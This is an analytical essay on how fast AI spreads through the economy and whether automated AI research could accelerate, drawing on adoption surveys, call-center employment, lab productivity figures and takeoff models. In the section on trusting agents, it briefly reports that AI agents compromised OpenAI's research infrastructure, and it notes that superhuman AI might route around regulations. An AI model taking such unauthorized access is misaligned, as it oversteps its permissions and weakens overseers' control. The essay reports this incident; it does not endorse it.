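"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these into products and applications. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. In an example from the law review site Jotwell, the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading large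 numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Different factors limit the speed of each activity, so faster invention doesn't by itself make law firms change how they work.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the position when they announced STABL, a non-profit group that will study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by capabilities. They want existing institutions to reform. They contrast their view with technological determinism, the belief that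 superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks, and with attempts to fit AI into unchanged institutions.

The restated theses give no number of years. This makes them easier to defend than the original forecast but less useful for predicting takeoff, because organizations could be the main limit on a transformation whether it takes five years or fifty.

A blog post, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argues that electricity and personal computers are the wrong comparison for AI, because search engines, social media and smartphones took off within years, and because earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI can replace it. The critic sees slow adoption as evidence about institutions, not about the technology, but still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035. The two sides therefore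 disagree less about adoption over the next decade than about what follows it.

The post also challenges the essay's claim that AI products need a lot of hand-written code around the model. AI now writes much of that code, which shortens the time from invention to application. An insurer could get a custom claims tool in days instead of months, though it would still need the records, tests and authority to use it.

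Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also object, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that doctors, lawyers and programmers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employers. This does differ from factory motors, which only the owner could install. But an employee who drafts letters faster can't reorganize the firm or let the AI approve a payment.

### How far AI has spread

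The share of firms that use AI, the share of work people do with it and the resulting change in output can differ widely. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts a weekly newsletter with AI or AI software handles all its invoices.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts it at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026, from a government comparison of expected and actual use. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports that in August roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the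 largest used AI. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

The usual S-shaped curve of adoption gives a rough sense of the speed:

share of adopters = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *t*₀ is the year in which half of all firms have adopted, and *k* determines how fast adoption spreads. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*k* years. Electricity's rise from 10% to 80% of factory power in 30 years implies a *k* of 0.12, or 37 years from 10% to 90%. The rise in AI use from 18% to 21% of US firms in about half a year implies a *k* of roughly 0.38, or 12 years. At that pace, 90% of firms would use AI by about 2035. The estimate is fragile, because the date would be about five years later if the second figure were 20% instead of 21%, and some firms may never need AI.

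Individual workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, though few of them used it for most of the day. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run that survey, estimated in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that generative AI assisted 5.7% of all US working hours in August 2025, up from their estimate of 0.5% to 3.5% a year earlier.

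| Measure, United States | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Firms using AI | just over 21% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| People using generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 5.7% | August 2025 |
| Working time saved, as reported by workers | 1.6% | August 2025 |

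Workers who save time with AI don't necessarily produce more. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but their pay and recorded hours had not measurably changed. The data cover 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could do much less than today's agents.

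AI companies' own figures show very wide but mostly personal use. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and academic co-authors, found that 73% of messages from consumer accounts had nothing to do with work.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* puts the figure at $100 billion by July 2026. The share of US firms using AI rose by only a few percentage points over roughly the same period. Much of the new revenue therefore probably came from existing customers using AI more heavily.

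That revenue is 1% of the $10 trillion a year that Davidson expected 20%-AI to add if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Customers usually gain more than they pay, but even if they gained ten times as much, the total would be $1 trillion a year, a tenth of Davidson's figure.

### Call centers

Customer support should be one of the easiest kinds of work to hand to AI. It consists of conversation, companies keep recordings and transcripts, and many employees leave each year, so an employer can shrink its staff by not replacing them. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said customer support as a job category would be "totally, totally gone", according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

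The decline in call center employment has so far been small but persistent. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had grown year on year in every quarter from 2009 until two years ago, and has since fallen for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT launched, it stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

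The Philippines, one of the industry's main hubs, appears to be an exception. Its contact centers and related business services employed 1.68 million people, according to industry figures in Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that they added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7%.

Philippine call center employment is growing more slowly than before. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that it nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025, an average increase of just under 8% a year. The wider outsourcing industry has also cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Companies may still be moving jobs from rich countries to the Philippines while AI reduces the total number of jobs. American proposals to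 discourage offshoring could also be slowing growth, so AI need not explain all of the slowdown.

AI that only assists employees could explain the whole global decline. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems support staff solved per hour by 15%. If every call center gained that much and the number of calls stayed the same, employers would need 13% fewer people, more than twice the observed fall. However, cheaper support might lead companies to offer more of it. The totals so far show no sign that AI has replaced most of the work.

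The losses may fall first on people who haven't been hired yet. The Straits Times cites an August 2026 Stanford study of US payroll data, which found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers describe the pattern as an early indicator and don't claim that AI caused it.

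### Slow diffusion or missing capability?

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI's limited use so far reflects a lack of capability, which people mistake for slow diffusion. Companies routinely hire people without redesigning their workflows. A new employee reads old documents, learns from colleagues and is gradually given more authority. Patel argued that an AI that could do the same would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read the company's files in minutes, and copying an AI that had already proved itself would be less risky than hiring someone new. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he took the AI companies' far smaller revenue as a sign that their models were not yet complete workers. He thinks the main thing they lack is the ability to keep learning on the job.

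Full automation may require less restructuring than partial automation, which Davidson describes as difficult. An AI that does a whole job can take the employee's place, with the same inputs and the same manager. If the AI does only half the job, the employer has to arrange handovers and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

If Davidson is right, adoption could be slow for years and then very fast. A firm that needs four years to reorganize around AI that can do half of each job might sensibly wait if AI that can do whole jobs will arrive in three. Slow adoption of today's systems would then be poor evidence about how quickly firms would adopt 100%-AI.

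Offshoring provides partial evidence of how quickly companies would adopt AI that can do a whole job. Around 2000, American companies began moving large amounts of support work to the Philippines, where people can do the entire job for much less than Americans earn. The industry is still growing 25 years later. Some of the delay comes from recruitment, office space and language training, which AI doesn't need. But clients also had to write down their procedures, share customer data and decide which work to hand over, and they would have to do much of this for AI too.

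Amodei disputed Patel's view in their February 2026 interview. He pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which start-ups and individual developers took up months before large companies, which had to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews. Both groups could buy the same tool at the same time, so a missing capability can't explain the difference. The delay Amodei described was much shorter than the lags for earlier technologies.

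Better data could separate the two explanations, as the table shows.

| What researchers could observe | Expected result if capability is missing | Expected result if diffusion is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Firms switch to a better model and change nothing else | Output per worker soon rises | Output per worker hardly changes |
| New and old firms do the same work with the same model | Both still need people for the same tasks | New firms need far fewer people |
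| Companies record why they ended AI trials | The AI's work was wrong or incomplete | The AI lacked access, approval or trained users |
| AI agents attempt whole freelance projects with all the files supplied | Clients reject most of the work | Clients accept most of the work |

The Remote Labor Index, launched by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects. At launch, the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a standard that a client would accept. No old workflow or cautious manager held the agent back, so this was strong evidence that the models of the time lacked the necessary capability. Models have improved so much since then that the original score is weak evidence about late 2026. In the more recent CRUX experiments, agents had ample resources but still wrote papers that experts rejected, which suggests that they also lacked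 the capability for open-ended research.

The business surveys contain some evidence of delay. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' plans implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but TechInformed reports that it grew by only 14%. The survey doesn't show whether firms were slow to start or had tried AI and found it inadequate. By late 2025 the gap had closed. Just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI in six months, and just over 21% were using it when the six months ended. Firms now begin using AI about when they expect to, so any long delay must come later, between first use and handing over whole jobs.

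Examples from individual companies support both explanations. Salesforce cut about 4,000 of its 9,000 support jobs, so a large company can reorganize quickly when its managers believe that AI can do the work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 support agents. A year later its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring human support agents again. Klarna had adopted AI eagerly, so slow diffusion doesn't explain why it went back to human staff.

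The explanations also overlap, because reliability is itself a capability. An AI that almost never makes serious mistakes needs less checking, and one that can read messy old databases needs less data preparation. Better AI could therefore remove some of the work that slows adoption. It could do less about a manager who doesn't want to lose a department or a client who wants a person to hold responsible.

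### New firms built around AI

A new firm doesn't have an old workflow to redesign. It can keep its records in a form AI can read, hire a small staff who expect to work with AI, and give AI authority over routine decisions from the start. David found a similar pattern in electrification, where growing industries that were building new factories switched to electric power sooner than industries whose old plants were still usable.

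Anysphere, which makes the AI programming tool Cursor, shows how fast a new AI company can grow. It started in 2022, and by November 2025 it had about 300 employees and annualized revenue of $1 billion, or more than $3 million per employee. But programmers adopt new tools unusually quickly, and Anysphere didn't need a licence, a branch network or access to customers' medical records.

New firms in regulated fields have to start with narrower services. In May 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Clients have to approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work.

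Even a much better competitor needs time to win customers. A firm that starts with 0.1% of its market and doubles its share every year takes nine years to reach half. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, and 30 years later online sales were only about 16% of American retail. But Walmart and other older retailers built online shops of their own, and insurers or law firms could likewise copy or buy the AI-based firms that threaten them.

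## Whether these limits slow AI research itself

AI companies can use their own AI without winning over customers or redesigning an old business. If it speeds up their research, capabilities could improve faster and faster while most other firms are still deciding which tasks to hand over. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assess this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Davidson, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, and they focus on a version that needs no new chips.

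### Why a laboratory may escape the limits

AI research is mostly digital, so a laboratory that trains a better model can use it to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A short test can often show whether a change to a training program achieves the same score with less compute, while a drug researcher may wait years for an equally clear answer.

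Inside a laboratory, adoption can take months instead of decades. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August that researcher used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and by November OpenAI put the figure at $2,400. Before June, agents in the research organization worked fewer total hours than its people did, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

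Few rules prevent AI developers from automating their own research. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting requirements either don't adequately cover the AI that developers use for this research or don't specify what to report. Developers also have a strong motive to automate, because it would put them ahead of their rivals, and they have better data on their own workflows than anyone else.

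Chan and colleagues accept that even if such a laboratory produced superhuman AI, the outside economy might change little, because the limits on experiments, supplies and approvals would remain.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of the company's R&D that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed unaided 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code that serves models.

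These figures don't translate directly into faster progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

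METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They measured improvement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

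Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of this evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

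If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms, which must then improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, researchers must work four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). Ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

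On these numbers, bottlenecks already cancel most of the gain from AI, since people who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress. How much faster people must work to double progress is very uncertain. The guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, while Anthropic's statement at the time implied about fortyfold.

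### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues consider four frictions that could keep automated research from accelerating: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. They weigh these against the size of the AI workforce. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. OpenAI's chips could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's models. Allowing for uncertainty, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

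Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating depends on the return to research effort, *r*. This is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality then comes sooner than the last. At exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and below 1 each doubling takes longer and progress fades. In the underlying model,

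growth rate of software quality ∝ A^(λ − β), with r = λ/β

where *A* is software quality, λ is how strongly additional research effort speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Davidson's 2023 model used a similar figure, 1.25.

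Averaging over the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress, then progress becomes ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half. With a λ of 0.8 and a β of 1, each doubling would instead take 15% longer than the one before.

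The data can't rule out that slower outcome. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress fades. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some algorithms, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some gains that researchers credited to better ideas may therefore have required more compute, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise *r*.

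### The other three frictions

Experimental compute could limit AI research much as the supply of patients limits clinical trials, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with fixed compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, a figure from American manufacturing, unlimited AI researchers could make software progress at most about six times as fast. At 0.83, the low end of the paper's likely range for AI research, the maximum is about 30 times.

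Chan and colleagues think data may be less of a problem for AI research than for fields such as biology, because agents can test a change and see at once whether it helps.

Tasks that AI can't do may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of the original, and no further improvement to it can cut the total below half. A process may also be close to a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

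The gap between OpenAI's 79% and 25% completion rates shows that automation is uneven, but not which tasks will stay difficult. In theory, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can make up for such gaps, but nobody has measured how strong the remaining bottlenecks are in a real laboratory.

Training runs are the most important slow process, and they can take three months or more. If each model had to finish training before it could help with the next, a laboratory with three-month runs could produce at most four generations a year, however fast its researchers worked. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, the laboratory's methods would advance as much during one of those runs as they now do in two and a half years.

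Laboratories can avoid part of this wait by continuing to improve an existing model through post-training. More efficient algorithms also shorten training, so if efficiency triples, a model that took three months takes one month on the same chips. A laboratory loses that saving if it trains a larger model instead, as developers usually have. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much training time limits progress, and they are unsure how much these workarounds can help.

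### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Anthropic's doubled pace came while its staff and computing power were still growing, so it doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. To test for that, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into three factors that researchers can try to estimate:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

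They set the return to research at 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the ECI, which rises about 6.5 points across models for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. One more point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, therefore takes roughly 15% better algorithms. If that point makes research at least 15% more productive, the feedback loop sustains itself.

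They estimate the actual gain by comparing two dates. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

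The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Labour is also only part of research effort, so speeding people up fourfold raises total effort by less than fourfold.

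But the return may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If productivity rose only 1.3-fold over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent return would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and METR's later finding of faster progress is consistent with that view.

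The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving and how fast research effort has been growing. The table applies the same formula to other growth rates. The 2.5-fold and tenfold rates for algorithms come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, while the ninefold rate for research effort is only an illustration.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
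|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 0.5 | 31% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a 9% gain would already be enough to reach the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and research effort may be growing faster now. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun by spring 2026, and it provides very little evidence about 2027.

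### How outside limits still reach the laboratory

Slow adoption can hold back research by limiting the revenue that helps pay for chips and staff. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A minority of firms that use AI heavily can evidently pay for a great deal of research before most of the economy adopts AI.

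Investors can also pay for research in advance. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, not current revenue, finances most of the laboratories' spending. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in early November, Anthropic was planning what could be the largest initial public offering of stock ever. Outside investment makes research depend less on this year's customers and more on investors' beliefs about future ones. If investors concluded that adoption would take decades, they could cut funding while sales were still rising.

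A loss of funding would matter most before AI could do all the research. Until then, developers rely on larger training runs and more staff, both of which cost more each year. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, revenue adds to the feedback loop, but the laboratory's own research loop would remain even if AI earned its developer nothing extra. A company that had already automated its research could keep using the chips it owned. By Chan and colleagues' figures, it would need about a year and a half to reach ten times today's pace, which may be less time than a shortage of customers would take to shrink its budget.

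Political resistance affects AI laboratories by limiting the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that companies cancelled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Such cancellations would do little to stop an acceleration driven purely by software, but they would slow one that still needed more compute.

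Human judgment is harder for a laboratory to buy or stockpile. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Very little of what its agents wrote in August was high-level planning. If people still had to do work that once took 10% of research time, and did it no faster, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to tenfold even if AI did everything else instantly.

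AI is improving at some of these choices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes tests in which Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The tests covered which step to take next in a project. That is easier than judging whether a project is worth doing, which the CRUX agents and the models in the TASTE test did much worse. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November test of six models on the group's own work tasks. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the group's standard for employees.

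A laboratory also needs agents it can trust. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% within a week. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restriction slowed work on the strongest model but left most of the chips in use.

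## Could capable AI arrive early and spread slowly?

A laboratory can use a new model in its own research within weeks, while a hospital or an insurer may need years to adopt it. Capable AI could therefore exist for a long time before it does most of the economy's work. In 2023, Davidson weakly expected such a delay if AI is aligned with its developers' goals. His median estimate for capability takeoff was about three years, but he thought AI would take about ten years to go from being actually used in 20% of economic tasks to being used in more than 95%.

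New technologies typically take decades to noticeably affect economic growth, and workers and organizations that AI is about to replace will try to keep it out. Davidson also expected people to be cautious about letting AI make nearly all decisions, even with strong evidence that it was safe.

He was not confident in the estimate. AI companies might hold back superhuman AI and then release it all at once, and such AI might quickly find ways around regulations and other obstacles. The ten-year figure is also a personal judgment that doesn't come from his model.

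### What a ten-year lag does to the forecast

Suppose AI takes ten years after 100%-AI arrives to be used for nearly all tasks, whatever the compute requirement. If capability takeoff takes three years, the period from 20%-AI to nearly full use lasts 13 years. If a lower compute requirement halves capability takeoff to a year and a half, the period lasts 11.5 years, only about a tenth shorter.

The compute requirement would still affect the date. In Davidson's simulations, lowering it from 1e36 to about 1e31 FLOP brought full automation forward from 2043 to 2034. With a ten-year lag, nearly full use would come in 2044 instead of 2053.

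How long impact takeoff itself lasts depends on whether some tasks wait longer than others:

impact takeoff = capability takeoff + lag for the last tasks − lag for the first tasks

If every task waits ten years between AI being able to do it and AI being used for it, impact takeoff starts ten years later but lasts as long as capability takeoff. Davidson estimates three years for capability takeoff and ten for impact takeoff, which implies that the last tasks wait about seven years longer than the first. If that difference stayed the same, halving capability takeoff would shorten impact takeoff from ten years to 8.5, or by 15%.

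The compute requirement matters more if capable AI shortens the ten-year lag. That would happen if the lag consists of work such as converting records, testing systems and redesigning jobs, and 100%-AI makes that work go several times as fast.

| Speed-up of adoption work | Remaining lag | Whole period, 3-year capability takeoff | Whole period, 1.5-year capability takeoff | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
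| None | 10 years | 13 years | 11.5 years | 12% |
| 2 times | 5 years | 8 years | 6.5 years | 19% |
| 5 times | 2 years | 5 years | 3.5 years | 30% |
| 20 times | 6 months | 3.5 years | 2 years | 43% |

With a twentyfold speed-up, the reduction is close to 50%, which is what it would be with no lag. But if half of the lag is spent waiting for things AI can't speed up, such as court rulings or long trials, the lag never falls below five years and the reduction never exceeds 19%.

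### Three versions of slow spread

In the mildest version, AI spreads late but completely, as electricity did. Firms adopt it as they retrain staff, replace old systems and gain confidence in its work, and growth stays above normal until they have caught up. This requires the obstacles to be temporary and to differ enough between firms and industries that they don't all disappear together. Better AI also must not speed up adoption much, or the catch-up would be abrupt.

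Weak links could instead limit output long after AI has spread everywhere it can. 100%-AI can do every cognitive task, so the limit would have to come from something else. Robots might still be bad at some physical work, land or energy might be scarce, the law might reserve tasks for people, or customers might insist on a human nurse or teacher. The scarce input would also need to be hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution well below 1, and to stay scarce for decades. That would be hard to meet for robots and energy, because high prices reward anyone who can supply more. Laws and preferences could last longer, since better technology doesn't by itself change them.

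Unused capability could also build up and then come into use suddenly. Suppose AI can do 80% of cognitive tasks, but firms use it for only 10% because of a licensing law and the developers' decision to keep their best models for research. If both obstacles disappeared in the same year, firms could expand AI use without waiting for further technical progress. Such a sudden increase would require a few obstacles that hold back many industries at once and can be removed quickly.

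A sudden release also needs enough chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers. The US labor force alone has about 170 million people. Unless AI became much cheaper to run, a sudden release would probably take several years, and physical work would still have to wait for robots.

Different industries could follow different paths. Legal services might change suddenly after a reform, for example, while planning rules continued to limit housing.

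### Does early arrival lengthen the lag?

If capable AI arrives early, robot makers, organizations and legislators will have less time to prepare. If the number of industrial robots keeps growing by 9% a year, there will be about twice as many in 2043 as in 2034. On the adoption curve fitted earlier to US firms, about 40% of firms would be using AI at the end of 2028 and more than 80% by 2034. A medical device maker that got a very capable model in 2027 would have to plan around EU rules that don't take effect until August 2028.

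Even a small effect of this kind could reverse the relation between early arrival and fast takeoff. In the example above, the lower compute requirement brings 100%-AI forward by nine years and shortens capability takeoff by a year and a half. If earlier arrival lengthened the lag by more than a year and a half, or two months for each year of earlier arrival, getting from 20%-AI to nearly full use would take longer in the early scenario than in the later one.

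However, AI's full impact would come later in the early scenario only if the lag grew by more than nine years. A slower spread is therefore much more plausible than a later date for full use.

Early arrival could also shorten the lag. Few professions have won laws that reserve their work for people, and an early arrival would give the others less time to do so. Firms may learn little from extra years with weak systems, since they can't test a workflow for AI that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has measured which effects are larger, so the two-month threshold shows how little it would take to reverse the relation, but not that it will reverse.

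### Tyler Cowen's case for slow takeoff

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI's abilities but expects slow change. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. If growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, the economy would be about 16% larger after 30 years than if it had kept growing at 2%, although many people would notice little change from one year to the next.

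Part of Cowen's argument is the cost disease. Inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidize already make up much of the economy, and their share will grow as AI makes other things cheaper. Cowen doubts that these sectors will adopt AI quickly, and points to university faculty senates as an example of why. He also thinks people will increasingly hold AI back, for example when regulators can't approve drugs as fast as AI invents them.

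Cowen applies the O-ring model to teams of people and AI. When the quality of a team's work depends on its worst performer, a smarter model will add little, because the worst performer will soon be human. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that extra intelligence doesn't raise productivity dramatically.

The O-ring argument is strong as long as people remain on the team. A firm run entirely by AI would have no human weak link inside it, though its customers and regulators would still be people. The evidence from wages is weaker, because an inventor's salary is usually small compared with the invention's value to everyone else.

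Cowen also notes that American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year, despite enormous changes in technology. He admits he can't fully explain this, and warns against confidence in any forecast far from that rate. The record is good evidence about countries that already use the best available technology. But China's economy grew by more than 9% a year on average for about three decades after 1978, partly because it could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed. A large stock of unused AI capability would give rich countries a similar chance to grow by adopting existing technology.

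Finally, Cowen argued in February 2025 that market prices did not point to a rapid transformation, although traders knew about AI. Prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Forecasters with access to much the same information later underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

### Would superhuman AI remove the barriers?

A common reply to Cowen is that AI able to outperform people at everything would also be better than people at overcoming obstacles to its use. It could convert a hospital's old records, run the safety tests and write the software that connects everything. Davidson suggests that it might also use honest arguments to persuade regulators to allow wider use so that it could cure diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are outside the AI system.

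The argument is most convincing when the obstacle is a need for labor, because AI can supply it. Where people oppose AI because they would lose income, its owners could share the gains with them. Dockworkers on the US West Coast accepted new machinery in 1960 in return for employer payments that funded early retirement and guaranteed wages. Similar deals could win over some of today's opponents, but someone would have to negotiate one with each group.

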